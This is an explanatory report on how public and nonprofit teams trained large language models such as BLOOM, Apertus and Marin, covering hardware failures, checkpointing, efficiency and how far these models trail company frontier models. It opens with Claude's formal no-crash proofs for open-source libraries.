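A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program, but writing one used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. They started from 239 existing fuzz tests and turned each into a statement that the program would finish without a crash, memory error or failed check on any input under 64 megabytes. The proof checker Rocq verified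 the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During this work, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. It also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard.

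The no-crash proofs apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V chips, which few servers use, and to the particular functions that the fuzz tests call. More generally, *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a proof covers only the model of the system and the statement that somebody chose to prove. Heartbleed was a memory error, so a proof like these could have ruled it out if a test had covered that part of OpenSSL. Such a proof wouldn't have caught Log4Shell, because Log4j was doing what its developers had designed it to do. A proof about clean source code wouldn't have stopped the xz attacker, Jia Tan, either, since part of the backdoor was only in the packaged release. Jia Tan had also persuaded Google's OSS-Fuzz project, the source of the tests that Claude later worked from, to turn off a feature of its xz testing that might have exposed the backdoor.

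### What transfers to AI models

A public laboratory could use Linux, PyTorch and vLLM for free, and it could organize some of its other work the way those projects do. People in different places can write evaluation questions, clean data or improve the training software, and others can check each piece. Fully open models, whose developers publish the data recipe and code, make this easier.

Pre-training is much harder to divide. Suppose that each of the 3,021 developers of Linux 7.3 lent a gaming graphics card that sustains 5 × 10¹³ useful operations per second. For the run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations that would take JUPITER about a week, they would need:

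(6 × 10²⁴) / (3,021 × 5 × 10¹³) ≈ 4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 15 months

The real figure would be far worse, because the cards would have to keep exchanging updates to the model. For 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes, which takes more than four hours to send over a 100-megabit home connection. Standard training shares an update after every batch, many thousands of times in a run. Researchers have trained models over the internet by sharing updates less often, but with far less compute than frontier models use. Somebody still has to own or rent a large cluster, which a foundation can't get through donated labor.

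Models are also harder to repair than code. If one of the 18,765 changes in Linux 7.3 causes a problem, a maintainer can usually remove it and keep the rest. Training adjusts all of a model's parameters together, so there is rarely a single faulty piece to remove, and training the model to stop doing one thing can change how it does others. Proofs could cover the software that runs a model, but nobody yet knows how to write a precise mathematical statement that the model will never give dangerous help.

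Patching works for Log4j because the people who run a vulnerable copy are the potential victims, so they want the new version. With a published AI model, the person who has the old copy may intend to cause harm and therefore want to keep it, and the developer can't recall the weights. A public laboratory could avoid this by keeping the weights private and serving the model itself, which would let it replace a faulty version for everyone at once. But it would then have to run a round-the-clock service, which foundations mostly leave to companies.

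## How BLOOM, Apertus and Marin were trained

A software foundation can't build a training cluster with donated labor, but three public or nonprofit teams have trained large language models on borrowed clusters and published detailed accounts of the work. An international workshop trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022, and Swiss universities trained Apertus on a Swiss one in 2025. The American nonprofit Open Athena finished pre-training its largest Marin model in November 2026, using computing power that a charitable foundation donated. We can't calculate a success rate from three completed runs, but these accounts are the most direct evidence on whether public and nonprofit teams can train such models at all, and they describe the failures at length.

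### BLOOM

BLOOM was the idea of Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. He wanted to compete with the big technology companies and give the result away. GENCI, the French agency that funds public supercomputers, granted the project time on one called Jean Zay. Hugging Face and French language researchers then opened the project to others as the BigScience workshop. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) reports more than 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, hundreds of whom contributed directly to something the project released.

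A much smaller group ran the training. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the company assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to it and paid for all the infrastructure except Jean Zay's computing time. BLOOM is therefore a borderline non-corporate project. It is good evidence that a public supercomputer can train a large model, but weaker evidence that a public body could have done so without Hugging Face.

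The team's first attempt at this scale, a model with 104 billion parameters, failed. The team trained it for several months on older chips, but the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting text, kept shooting up. Going back to an earlier saved copy usually only postponed the next failure. The engineers suspected the 16-bit number format, FP16, which can't represent numbers above about 65,500, so even 256 × 256 is too large. Jean Zay's new NVIDIA A100 chips supported another 16-bit format, BF16, which has a far wider range but less precision. Training tolerates imprecision fairly well because each adjustment is small and later ones correct the errors. Olatunji Ruwase, a Microsoft engineer, wrote the software that BLOOM needed to use BF16, and the problem went away.

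BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, far too many for one chip, so the team split the model across chips using Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, which NVIDIA and Microsoft had already written for this purpose. Each copy of the model ran on 48 chips, arranged in 12 groups of four. Each group held different layers, and its four chips shared the arithmetic within each layer. The 384 chips held eight copies, which were trained on different text at the same time, and the software combined their adjustments after every batch. Engineers from both companies also advised the team, and Microsoft's engineers spent many weeks on the team's needs.

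Hugging Face describes the two months before training began as the most difficult part. The team got the A100 chips at the last moment, its allocation of computing time had an end date, and some faults appeared only when it used all 48 eight-chip servers. BigScience started the run on 11 March 2022, and it went fairly smoothly after that. One person watched it most of the time, and nobody had to be on call at night because the team had members in both Europe and western Canada.

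One or two of the roughly 400 chips training BLOOM failed each week. Such failures lose little work if a team regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the training state. A checkpoint contains more than the parameters, because the software also keeps running averages that determine how far to adjust each one. BLOOM's parameters took up 329 gigabytes, but a full checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes. The team saved one every three hours, so a crash lost an hour and a half of work on average. Even two crashes a week would waste less than 2% of the time. After a chip failed, training continued on a spare node while Jean Zay's staff replaced the chip. A bug in PyTorch and full disks caused longer stops, of 5 to 10 hours each.

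BLOOM's published totals are enough to check how well the team used its hardware. The team trained the model on 366 billion tokens using 1,082,990 chip-hours, or about 3.9 × 10⁹ chip-seconds.

Training compute ≈ 6 × (1.76 × 10¹¹) × (3.66 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ operations

Speed per chip ≈ (3.9 × 10²³) / (3.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 10¹⁴ operations per second

An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ of these operations per second, so BLOOM's training averaged about 32% of peak speed. The team reports 50% for its fastest configuration, but that figure appears to include calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, which the formula leaves out. Downtime explains much less of the gap. Dividing the chip-hours by 384 chips gives 117 days, the full length of the run from March to July. At 100 batches every three hours, training alone would have taken about 109 days, so the team lost about a week to failures and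 restarts.

BLOOM's performance was respectable but not outstanding. BigScience Workshop calls BLOOM's benchmark results "competitive." On HELM, a set of mostly English tests from Stanford, BLOOM did about as well as the original GPT-3 from 2020 but worse than OPT, a Meta model of about the same size. This comparison is a little unfair to BLOOM, since only about 30% of its training text was in English and the rest was in 45 other languages and 13 programming languages.

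The decision to train such a large model on so little text probably hurt BLOOM more than all the hardware failures combined. In March 2022, just after training began, researchers at DeepMind showed that AI developers had been making this mistake, and that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. BLOOM had about two. With the same compute, the team could have trained a model with 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, which would probably have been better and cheaper to run. Because training had already begun, the team could do little except add 25 billion tokens at the end. OpenAI had made the same mistake with GPT-3, so it wasn't unique to public projects, but a company that trains a new model every few months can correct it much sooner than a workshop with one grant.

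### Apertus on the Alps supercomputer

Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, designed Apertus, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) supplied the computer and many of the engineers. No company had the central role that Hugging Face had in BLOOM. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* how they adapted a general scientific computer to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Most of them work at CSCS or the universities, but one works at NVIDIA and three at HPE, which built the computer.

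Alps has 10,752 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips, four to a node. Weather forecasters, climate scientists and many others use it too. CSCS divides the machine into virtual clusters, each with its own software, and staff can move nodes between clusters by changing the nodes' labels. This let them lend Apertus up to 4,096 chips when a deadline was close, and still guarantee it some progress when other projects needed most of the machine. This partly answers the worry that a public supercomputer can't serve scientists and a large training run at once, although Apertus never used even half of the GH200 chips.

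Preparation began in 2024. The universities pre-trained the 70-billion-parameter model and then a smaller one between March and early August 2025, and released both in early September. The larger run took about three months and over 6 million chip-hours.

Some problems arose before training began. To check which websites had opted out of AI training, researchers requested so many pages that internet providers' systems flagged a possible attack. Blocking CSCS's addresses would have cut off other scientists too. Converting the text into tokens took only about 60 node-hours, but it loaded the shared disks so heavily that other users had trouble reaching their files. The model also used an unusual mathematical function incompatible with part of PyTorch. CSCS engineers wrote a new version that worked, then made it about 20% faster.

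### How the engineers fixed the Apertus run

In early production runs, the number of tokens processed per second varied widely between runs with the same model and settings. The engineers compared the training logs with measurements from the rest of Alps and traced much of the variation to the disks, where unrelated projects were competing for access. Because reading training text involves many small requests and saving a checkpoint means writing a few huge files, the team moved the text to fast solid-state storage and kept the checkpoints on hard disks. The speed then became much steadier. The problem came back with the smaller version of Apertus, because a small model gets through text faster and so reads more from storage, even on fewer chips.

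Nodes also crashed frequently during long jobs. The cause was a race condition in the Linux kernel, a bug in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. NVIDIA's driver, the software that lets Linux use the chips, could trigger it. Kernel developers had fixed the bug in 2022, but the newest kernel that had passed testing on Alps didn't include the fix. The engineers added their own copy of the corrected function to NVIDIA's driver rather than wait for a new kernel.

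Another fault arose because the CPU and GPU in a GH200 chip can use the same memory. Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory. On Alps, it sometimes put them in the GPU's part and then failed to remove them, so training ran out of memory. The engineers cleared these files before each job and let a node join only if at least 90% of its GPU memory was available. NVIDIA has since fixed the fault in a newer driver.

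Other jobs crashed at startup, and crashed more often when they used more chips. The team first suspected the training code, but the fault was in an NVIDIA library that compiles code for the chips while a program runs. The engineers built a software package with a newer version of that one library, and the crashes stopped.

Many faults become more likely as a cluster grows, because a problem on one node can stop the whole job. Coles and colleagues found a clear example in post-training, where two programs on the same node sometimes chose the same network port. The chance of this was about 0.6% per node. On 256 nodes, the chance of at least one collision was:

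1 − (1 − 0.006)²⁵⁶ ≈ 79%

A test on four nodes would have caught the bug only about 2% of the time. BLOOM's engineers also found some faults only at full scale. A public laboratory therefore needs its whole cluster for some time before the final run starts, and a grant that pays only for that run would be too small.

The network was the hardest part to get right. The chips must combine their adjustments after every batch, so a delay between two of them can hold up thousands. In tests, the engineers saw the performance of these exchanges fall as the number of nodes grew. Working with the companies, they found that small control messages were getting stuck behind bulk data in the same queue. They changed the network software to put the messages in the proper queue. That software is open source and has included the fix since version 2.2, so other supercomputing centers can use it too. The team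 also combined many small exchanges into fewer large ones and fixed a bug in Megatron-LM that had made training on 4,096 chips unstable.

Other delays occurred because a storm interrupted the supply of lake water that cools Alps and because CSCS had other priorities, including work toward a supercomputing prize.

### Checkpoints, scaling efficiency and chip-hours

Apertus saved a checkpoint every 250 batches. Saving too often slows training down, and saving too rarely wastes more work after a crash. The team used a standard formula to balance the two:

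Best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If each save delays training by one minute and the system fails every five hours, or 300 minutes, the best interval between saves is √600, or about 24 minutes. These inputs are invented, but Apertus used a similar interval. It saved every 250 batches, which took about 24 minutes at full scale, where a batch of 16.8 million tokens took just under six seconds. Training continued while the system wrote each checkpoint, with only a small loss of speed.

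Doubling the number of chips doesn't quite double the training speed, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging data. Coles and colleagues measured this effect by dividing a batch of fixed size among more and more chips. Scaling efficiency is the actual speed as a share of what it would be if no time were lost to the extra coordination. At 4,096 chips it was about 80%, so the cluster did the work of roughly 3,300 chips without that loss. Each chip processed about 723 tokens per second.

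The reported totals agree with one another. The training text took up 63 terabytes, which at four bytes per token is a little under 16 trillion tokens, and the universities trained the model on about 15 trillion. At the measured speed:

Chip-hours ≈ (15 × 10¹²) / (723 × 3,600) ≈ 5.8 million

The actual figure was over 6 million chip-hours, and slow early runs and restarts could easily account for the difference. The calculated amount of training would take 59 days on 4,096 chips or 117 days on 2,048, so one would expect it to take about three months if the team's share of the machine changed during training.

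By the usual formula, training a 70-billion-parameter model at 723 tokens per second takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 31% of a GH200's peak. BLOOM's share was almost the same. This speed is a quarter below the one assumed earlier for JUPITER, which uses the same type of chip. At Apertus's speed, JUPITER would need nine or ten days instead of a week to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and probably longer, because coordinating 24,000 chips would waste more time.

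Meta reported using 38% to 43% of peak speed for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained in 2024 on up to 16,384 chips of the same generation. The Swiss team would have needed roughly a quarter less computing time if it had been as efficient as Meta. This difference in efficiency is much smaller than the difference in cluster size. It would matter in a close race, but a government could make up for it by buying more chips.

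Post-training caused new problems. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers and the software adjusts it according to how well they score, so the cluster has to run the model and train it at the same time. The available open-source software had rarely run on thousands of chips. Preparing a new version of the software package could take 8 to 10 hours, so mistakes caused long delays. By default, each chip also loaded its own copy of the 150-gigabyte model from disk. The engineers instead had one chip load the model and pass it to the others over the network. Eventually they could run reinforcement learning for 18 to 24 hours without interruption. An updated model, Apertus 1.5, followed in July 2026.

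### Marin's early models

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024 to develop language models with the code, data and results of each experiment open to anyone. Google lent them chips. Their first model had 8 billion parameters and matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026).

Training the next model, with 32 billion parameters, went much less smoothly. Marin had one full-time employee, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes just one person keeping the run going on most days. The run started on spare chips that Google could take back at any time. According to Marin's retrospective, the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 batches into the run. The usual remedy is QK norm, which rescales some of the numbers inside the model before it compares them,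 so that they can't grow out of control. The team had left it out because trial runs with 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone well without it. In its log of the repair, the team called itself "too proud, too foolish to try" what everyone else had learned. It added QK norm mid-run, kept the rest of the training state and moved to more reliable chips. The team also found and fixed contamination in its data and a fault in the way it shuffled the text.

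Hall concluded that the project could go no further with one person and borrowed chips. In 2025 Marin joined Open Athena, a nonprofit that technology entrepreneurs and investors founded to bring frontier AI to universities. The full-time staff grew from one to ten within about a year. They built software that automatically restarts a training run after a hardware failure, and trained two more models of a newer design. Hall writes that the work no longer depends on "improvisation and heroics."

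### Marin's 535-billion-parameter run

In September 2026 Open Athena announced a training run far larger than its previous ones. The model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated computing time on 768 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips at CoreWeave, a cloud company. The team first had to move all its software from Google's chips to NVIDIA's.

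Marin chose the size of its model to fit the time available. Larry Dial, who led the design, explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) that the chips were due in mid-July and the team wanted the best possible model by December. That left about 25 days to prepare, 80 to train and 15 in reserve. Dial mostly kept to methods that had worked in the two previous runs, because a slightly better design was not worth a higher risk of failing.

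In the month before launch, the team ran the new hardware as much as it could and checked the results for anything odd. In about one test run in ten, part of the model collapsed because the software made an error when it split a calculation across chips. The full run would last about 390,000 batches, so a rare error would have many chances to occur. Another problem was not visible at normal settings, but when the team made each adjustment to the model 20% larger, sudden spikes in one measurement grew from about 6 times its usual value to about 60 times. Dial's team found the component responsible and changed how the software trained it.

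Marin's model is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers' parameters are in 384 separate blocks, called experts, and the software sends each token to eight of them. The training state for the 535 billion parameters fills almost 8 tebibytes, so even 40 chips couldn't hold it. The team first planned a model with 360 billion parameters, the largest that would fit in one rack with its usual method. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes how the team reached 535 billion by keeping each expert on particular chips and sending the tokens to them. When too many tokens were assigned to the same expert, the software skipped some of the assignments, 3.4% in all. The chips ran at 21.5% of their peak speed, a much lower share than for BLOOM or Apertus, though mixture-of-experts models generally spend more time moving data.

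The same formula gives the size of the run:

Training compute ≈ 6 × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The model has almost eight times as many parameters as Apertus 70B, but training it took only about 40% as much compute. If each chip has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 768 chips running at 21.5% of that speed would need 70 days, which is close to the run's actual length of about 11 weeks.

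Pre-training finished on 5 November, nearly four weeks before the announced date of 1 December. Hall wrote in September that the run was "almost boringly well" behaved and that the team hadn't needed a pager system because the software recovered from hardware failures by itself. This is the strongest evidence in any of the three cases that a small nonprofit team can plan and complete a large run. But the run covers only pre-training. Feuer (2026) explains in *Post-Training in the Open* that good public data for reinforcement learning are very scarce, while other new AI companies buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams for this stage.

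### Predicting the result in advance

Before the 535-billion-parameter model was trained, Marin's team also publicly predicted its score on Paloma, which measures how well a model predicts text from many different sources. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as compute increases, so developers can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results and extend it. The largest run behind Marin's prediction used about 1/300 as much compute as the full run.

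Hall reports that the team's older scaling method predicted the result of a run 300 times larger to within 0.2%. Dial says both previous mixture-of-experts models came within 1% of their targets, with no spikes in the loss. Early in the new run, Hall wrote that it was matching the predictions, but the model had by then been trained on less than a quarter of its text, so this doesn't show how accurate the forecast was for the finished model.

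An error of 1% in the loss is also larger than it sounds, because the loss falls slowly as compute increases. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that ten times more compute lowered the loss by only about 11%. On that curve, a 1% error in the loss corresponds to an error of about 20% in the run's compute.

The Paloma forecast was a minimum for the model's performance, because the team planned to keep improving the run during training, and it did change the mix of training text. If the finished model does better than predicted, the improvement should be attributed partly to those changes. A public forecast is still useful to funders. A minister funding a large run could compare its loss with the forecast every week and find out early if something was wrong, which the deputy minister responsible for Phoenix never managed to do.

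### The companies behind each run

| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | Marin 535B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the training | Hugging Face and volunteers | Swiss universities and CSCS | Open Athena |
| Who paid for the computing | French government | Swiss government | Huang Foundation |
| Chips | 384 NVIDIA A100s | Up to 4,096 NVIDIA GH200s | 768 NVIDIA GB200s |
| Where the chips were | Public supercomputer | Public supercomputer | CoreWeave's cloud |
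| Source of the main training software | NVIDIA and Microsoft | NVIDIA, with Swiss changes | Marin, using Google's JAX |
| Training compute (operations) | 3.9 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of peak speed | 32% | 31% | 21.5% |

All three teams depended on NVIDIA for chips, and two also used its training code. Their data also came partly from companies. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model relied heavily on web text that NVIDIA had prepared. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that the new run started from 152 open datasets, but that a handful of open-source labs supplied most of the text. Held's team itself removed about 2 trillion duplicate tokens and ran more than 1,000 small experiments to decide how much of each kind of text to use. The Swiss universities used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to sort their post-training examples.

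A team can rely on suppliers and still be competent, and most AI companies buy NVIDIA's chips as well. A better test of competence is whether the team can work out what is wrong when the supplied parts fail. CSCS's engineers showed they could by tracing the startup crashes to an NVIDIA library and patching NVIDIA's driver to work around the Linux kernel bug, though they needed their industry partners' help to find the network fault. Marin's move from Google's chips to NVIDIA's suggests that a team with its own training software can even change suppliers.

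NVIDIA and HPE had good reasons to help. A successful public model advertises NVIDIA's chips and HPE's machines, and it was never going to take customers from OpenAI. NVIDIA's engineers might be less generous to a public laboratory that did threaten the company's biggest customers. Such a laboratory could keep using Megatron-LM, because the code is open, but it would be wise to write technical support into its chip contract instead of relying on goodwill.

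The runs were also small compared with those at the frontier, and using more chips means more failures. BLOOM's roughly 400 chips had one or two failures a week, or 2.5 to 5 per 1,000 chips. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, or about 3.3 a week per 1,000. The two counts don't cover exactly the same kinds of fault, but Jean Zay doesn't seem to have been much less reliable than Meta's cluster. At Meta's rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. If it saved a checkpoint every three hours, as BLOOM did, it would hardly ever reach the next checkpoint before failing. Even the 24-minute interval that Apertus used would waste much of the machine's time.

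Companies deal with this by detecting faults automatically, replacing nodes within minutes and saving checkpoints much more often. Public teams could learn to do the same, and Marin already recovers from failures without human help on 768 chips. But none of the three teams has done this on tens of thousands of chips, so their success is good evidence that public teams can manage runs of a few thousand chips and only suggestive evidence that they could manage a frontier run.

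Experience seems to have made a large difference. Marin struggled to train a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, but its 535-billion-parameter run a year later was uneventful, after it had hired nine people and trained several other models. CSCS has built some of its improvements from the Apertus run into its standard service, and it is developing tests to catch faulty nodes before a job starts. BigScience was a temporary workshop and never trained a larger successor to BLOOM. A government that paid for one model and then let the team break up would have to pay to rebuild most of this experience for the next one.

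## How far public models trail the frontier in compute and ability

Public teams can complete a training run on a few thousand chips, but they haven't kept pace with the frontier. The best recent evidence puts one nonprofit model about a year behind open-weight company models of similar size and closer to two years behind the best closed ones. The gap in training compute is much larger, though Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its recent models needed less compute than outsiders had assumed. Better methods seem to explain a good part of the gap in ability.

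### Training compute

Any developer that publishes a model's active parameters and training tokens has published enough to calculate its training compute. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centers, does this for Prelude, an experimental model on Italy's Leonardo supercomputer. Prelude has 9.09 billion parameters, and the consortium plans to train it on 10 trillion tokens:

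6 × (9.09 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

The table compares Prelude and five other public or nonprofit models with two company models. The research group Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

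| Model | Year | Training compute (operations) | Grok 4 used | DeepSeek V4 Pro used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 2024 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 2,300 times as much | 45 times as much |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1,300 times | 25 times |
| Prelude 9B (planned total) | 2026 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 900 times | 18 times |
| Marin 535B | 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 times | 4 times |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 130 times | 2.6 times |
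| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 80 times | 1.5 times |

Ranking these models by parameter count would give a quite different order. BLOOM has 19 times as many parameters as Prelude but used less compute than Prelude's full run will use. Marin 535B has the most parameters but used less compute than Apertus.

The compute gap between public models and the largest company run has widened since 2023. When BigScience released BLOOM in 2022, the largest known run was Google's PaLM, which had used about six times as much compute. A year later, Falcon 180B, from a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, was behind GPT-4 by about the same factor. By 2025, the largest company run had used 80 times as much compute as Apertus. Marin's 2026 run used about as much compute as PaLM had four years earlier.

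Epoch AI estimates that the compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, an 80-fold gap corresponds to:

ln 80 / ln 5 ≈ 2.7 years

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, all built by companies. The nearest thing to a public model on the list came from Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled oil company. Few companies publish how much compute they use for training, so Epoch inferred some of the totals from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small compared with the 80-fold gap in training compute.

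### Frontier models trained with less compute

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors.

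backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the total includes post-training. But the statement says only "most", and Vladimir Nesov argues in a reply that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 used about 3 × 10²⁶.

Even so, the disclosure changes what a public laboratory would need. At the speed per chip that the Swiss team achieved with Apertus, JUPITER's 24,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in:

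10²⁶ / (24,000 × 3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 160 days

Coordinating so many chips would add to that time, and the scientists who share JUPITER would object to losing it for half a year. Still, Europe already owns a machine that could do the computation needed to train some recent frontier models, though repeating Grok 4's training run would take it more than two years.

A public laboratory couldn't simply start the 160-day run, because Anthropic, like other companies, keeps its best methods secret. Finding such methods takes a great many experiments, which also use chips. The final run is therefore a poor measure of the computing power needed to reach the frontier, although it is usually the only part that outsiders can estimate.

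### National and nonprofit models

Most public projects aim to build a model that handles the national language well, respects local copyright law or can be examined in detail by researchers, rather than one that reaches the frontier. The computer scientist Alexandra Birch said through the University of Edinburgh that EuroLLM-22B is powerful enough for serious applications but small enough for universities to run and study.

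| Project | Sponsor | Model and size | Status | Outside partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | EU | Prelude, 9B | Still training in July 2026 | AI companies in the consortium |
| EuroLLM | EU and several universities | 22B | Released in 2026 | Artefact and Diabolocom, through doctoral students |
| ALIA | Spain | 40B | Released in 2025 | IBM |
| GPT-NL | Netherlands | Dutch and English model | Announced in 2023; training began in 2025 | Dutch news publishers |
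| SEA-LION | Singapore | First version 7B; fourth 27B | Later versions adapt company models | Google, among others |
| LLM-jp | Japan | 172B | Released in 2024 | Google and Sakura Internet, for computing |
| BharatGen | India | Param-1, 2.9B | Released in 2025; much larger model planned | IBM |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | OLMo 3, 32B | Released in 2025 | NVIDIA |
| Falcon | Abu Dhabi | 180B | Released in 2023; the 2025 flagship had 34B | Amazon, for computing |

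Several of these projects were late or became less ambitious. The Dutch government funded GPT-NL in 2023, but training didn't start for well over a year, partly because the team wanted permission to use its text. India's government announced funding in 2025 for a BharatGen model with up to a trillion parameters, more than 300 times as many as Param-1. The Abu Dhabi institute followed Falcon 180B with much smaller models, which are cheaper to run and can still outperform it. Singapore first trained SEA-LION from scratch, then switched to adapting models from Meta, Google and Alibaba for Southeast Asian languages, which was probably the best way to get a good Malay or Thai model on its budget.

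OpenEuroLLM shows that a project can be slow even when it has enough chips for its main run. Prelude uses 1,024 of the Leonardo supercomputer's chips, which are the same generation as BLOOM's. At BLOOM's speed per chip, the whole run would take about two months. Yet the consortium started in February 2025 and was still training Prelude in July 2026. It spent part of the first year working on data and training smaller models, with 2 billion parameters, to choose the mix of languages. In March 2026, OpenEuroLLM (2026) said it had secured time on four large European supercomputers for the rest of the project but would need more. It planned to follow its first general release, of about 8 billion parameters, with a larger model.

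Firms helped with nearly every project in the table, in very different roles. IBM helped Spain plan and apply its models, while SEA-LION's later versions depend on the company models they are built on. EuroLLM is mostly a university effort, but CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* credits two doctoral students who are on a French scheme that places researchers in companies.

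American universities also work at a small scale. Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* describes the first project the university gave sole use of most of its Marlowe cluster. The project trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 192 NVIDIA H100 chips, a quarter of the number used to train Marin 535B and about a thousandth of the number xAI had in early 2025.

### Benchmark scores and months behind

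The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the next best closed models were GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

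Companies' open-weight models score lower on this scale. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scores 152.7 in Epoch AI's data. The record score rose by 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, or 1.6 points a month. If it rose steadily, closed models passed 152.7 around the end of September 2025, between eight and nine months before GLM-5.2's release. GLM-5.2's score has an uncertainty range of 149 to 160, so the lag could be about 4 to 11 months. Z.ai and its competitor Moonshot have since released stronger models.

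The best evidence on a current nonprofit model comes from Marin, whose Snowball model is a mixture of experts with 67 billion parameters, of which it uses 2 billion for each token. Feuer estimates that Snowball is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. On the team's full set of benchmarks, its average rank among its peers was 8.13, slightly better than 8.93 for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The difference is not statistically significant, since it would have to be at least 4.14.

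| Public or nonprofit model | Released | Company model it roughly matched | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | GPT-3, from mid-2020 | 25 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024 (some tests) | 14 |
| Marin Snowball | October 2026 | GPT-OSS-20B, from August 2025 | 15 |

This table does not show that the lag has shrunk, because GPT-3 was the best language model in the world when it came out, while Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS-20B were well below the frontier from the start. OpenAI described GPT-OSS-20B as similar to its o3-mini, a closed model from January 2025. By that chain of comparisons, Snowball reached this level in October 2026, at least 21 months after closed models did.

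Snowball is also a small model, and Marin 535B should be much better because its training took about 20 times as much compute. But Open Athena finished pre-training it only in November 2026, and it can't be compared fairly with Fable or GLM until somebody has post-trained and tested it.

Companies also dominate open-weight AI. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of the most important open-weight releases from 2023 to August 2026, all from companies. Public and nonprofit bodies appear on a separate list of developers who also publish their data and code. Their models are better for studying how AI works, but anyone who just wants the most capable free model will download one from a company.

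### Results at equal compute

A public model can trail the frontier because its developers had fewer chips or because they used them less well. Comparing public and company models trained with about the same compute helps separate these explanations.

Apertus and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B are unusually easy to compare because both have 70 billion parameters and were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. In the Swiss team's own tests, the base models (before post-training) did about equally well on common sense and language understanding, but Llama scored higher on factual knowledge. Llama was also 14 months older, and methods had improved in that time, so a team as skilled as Meta's might have been expected to beat Llama.

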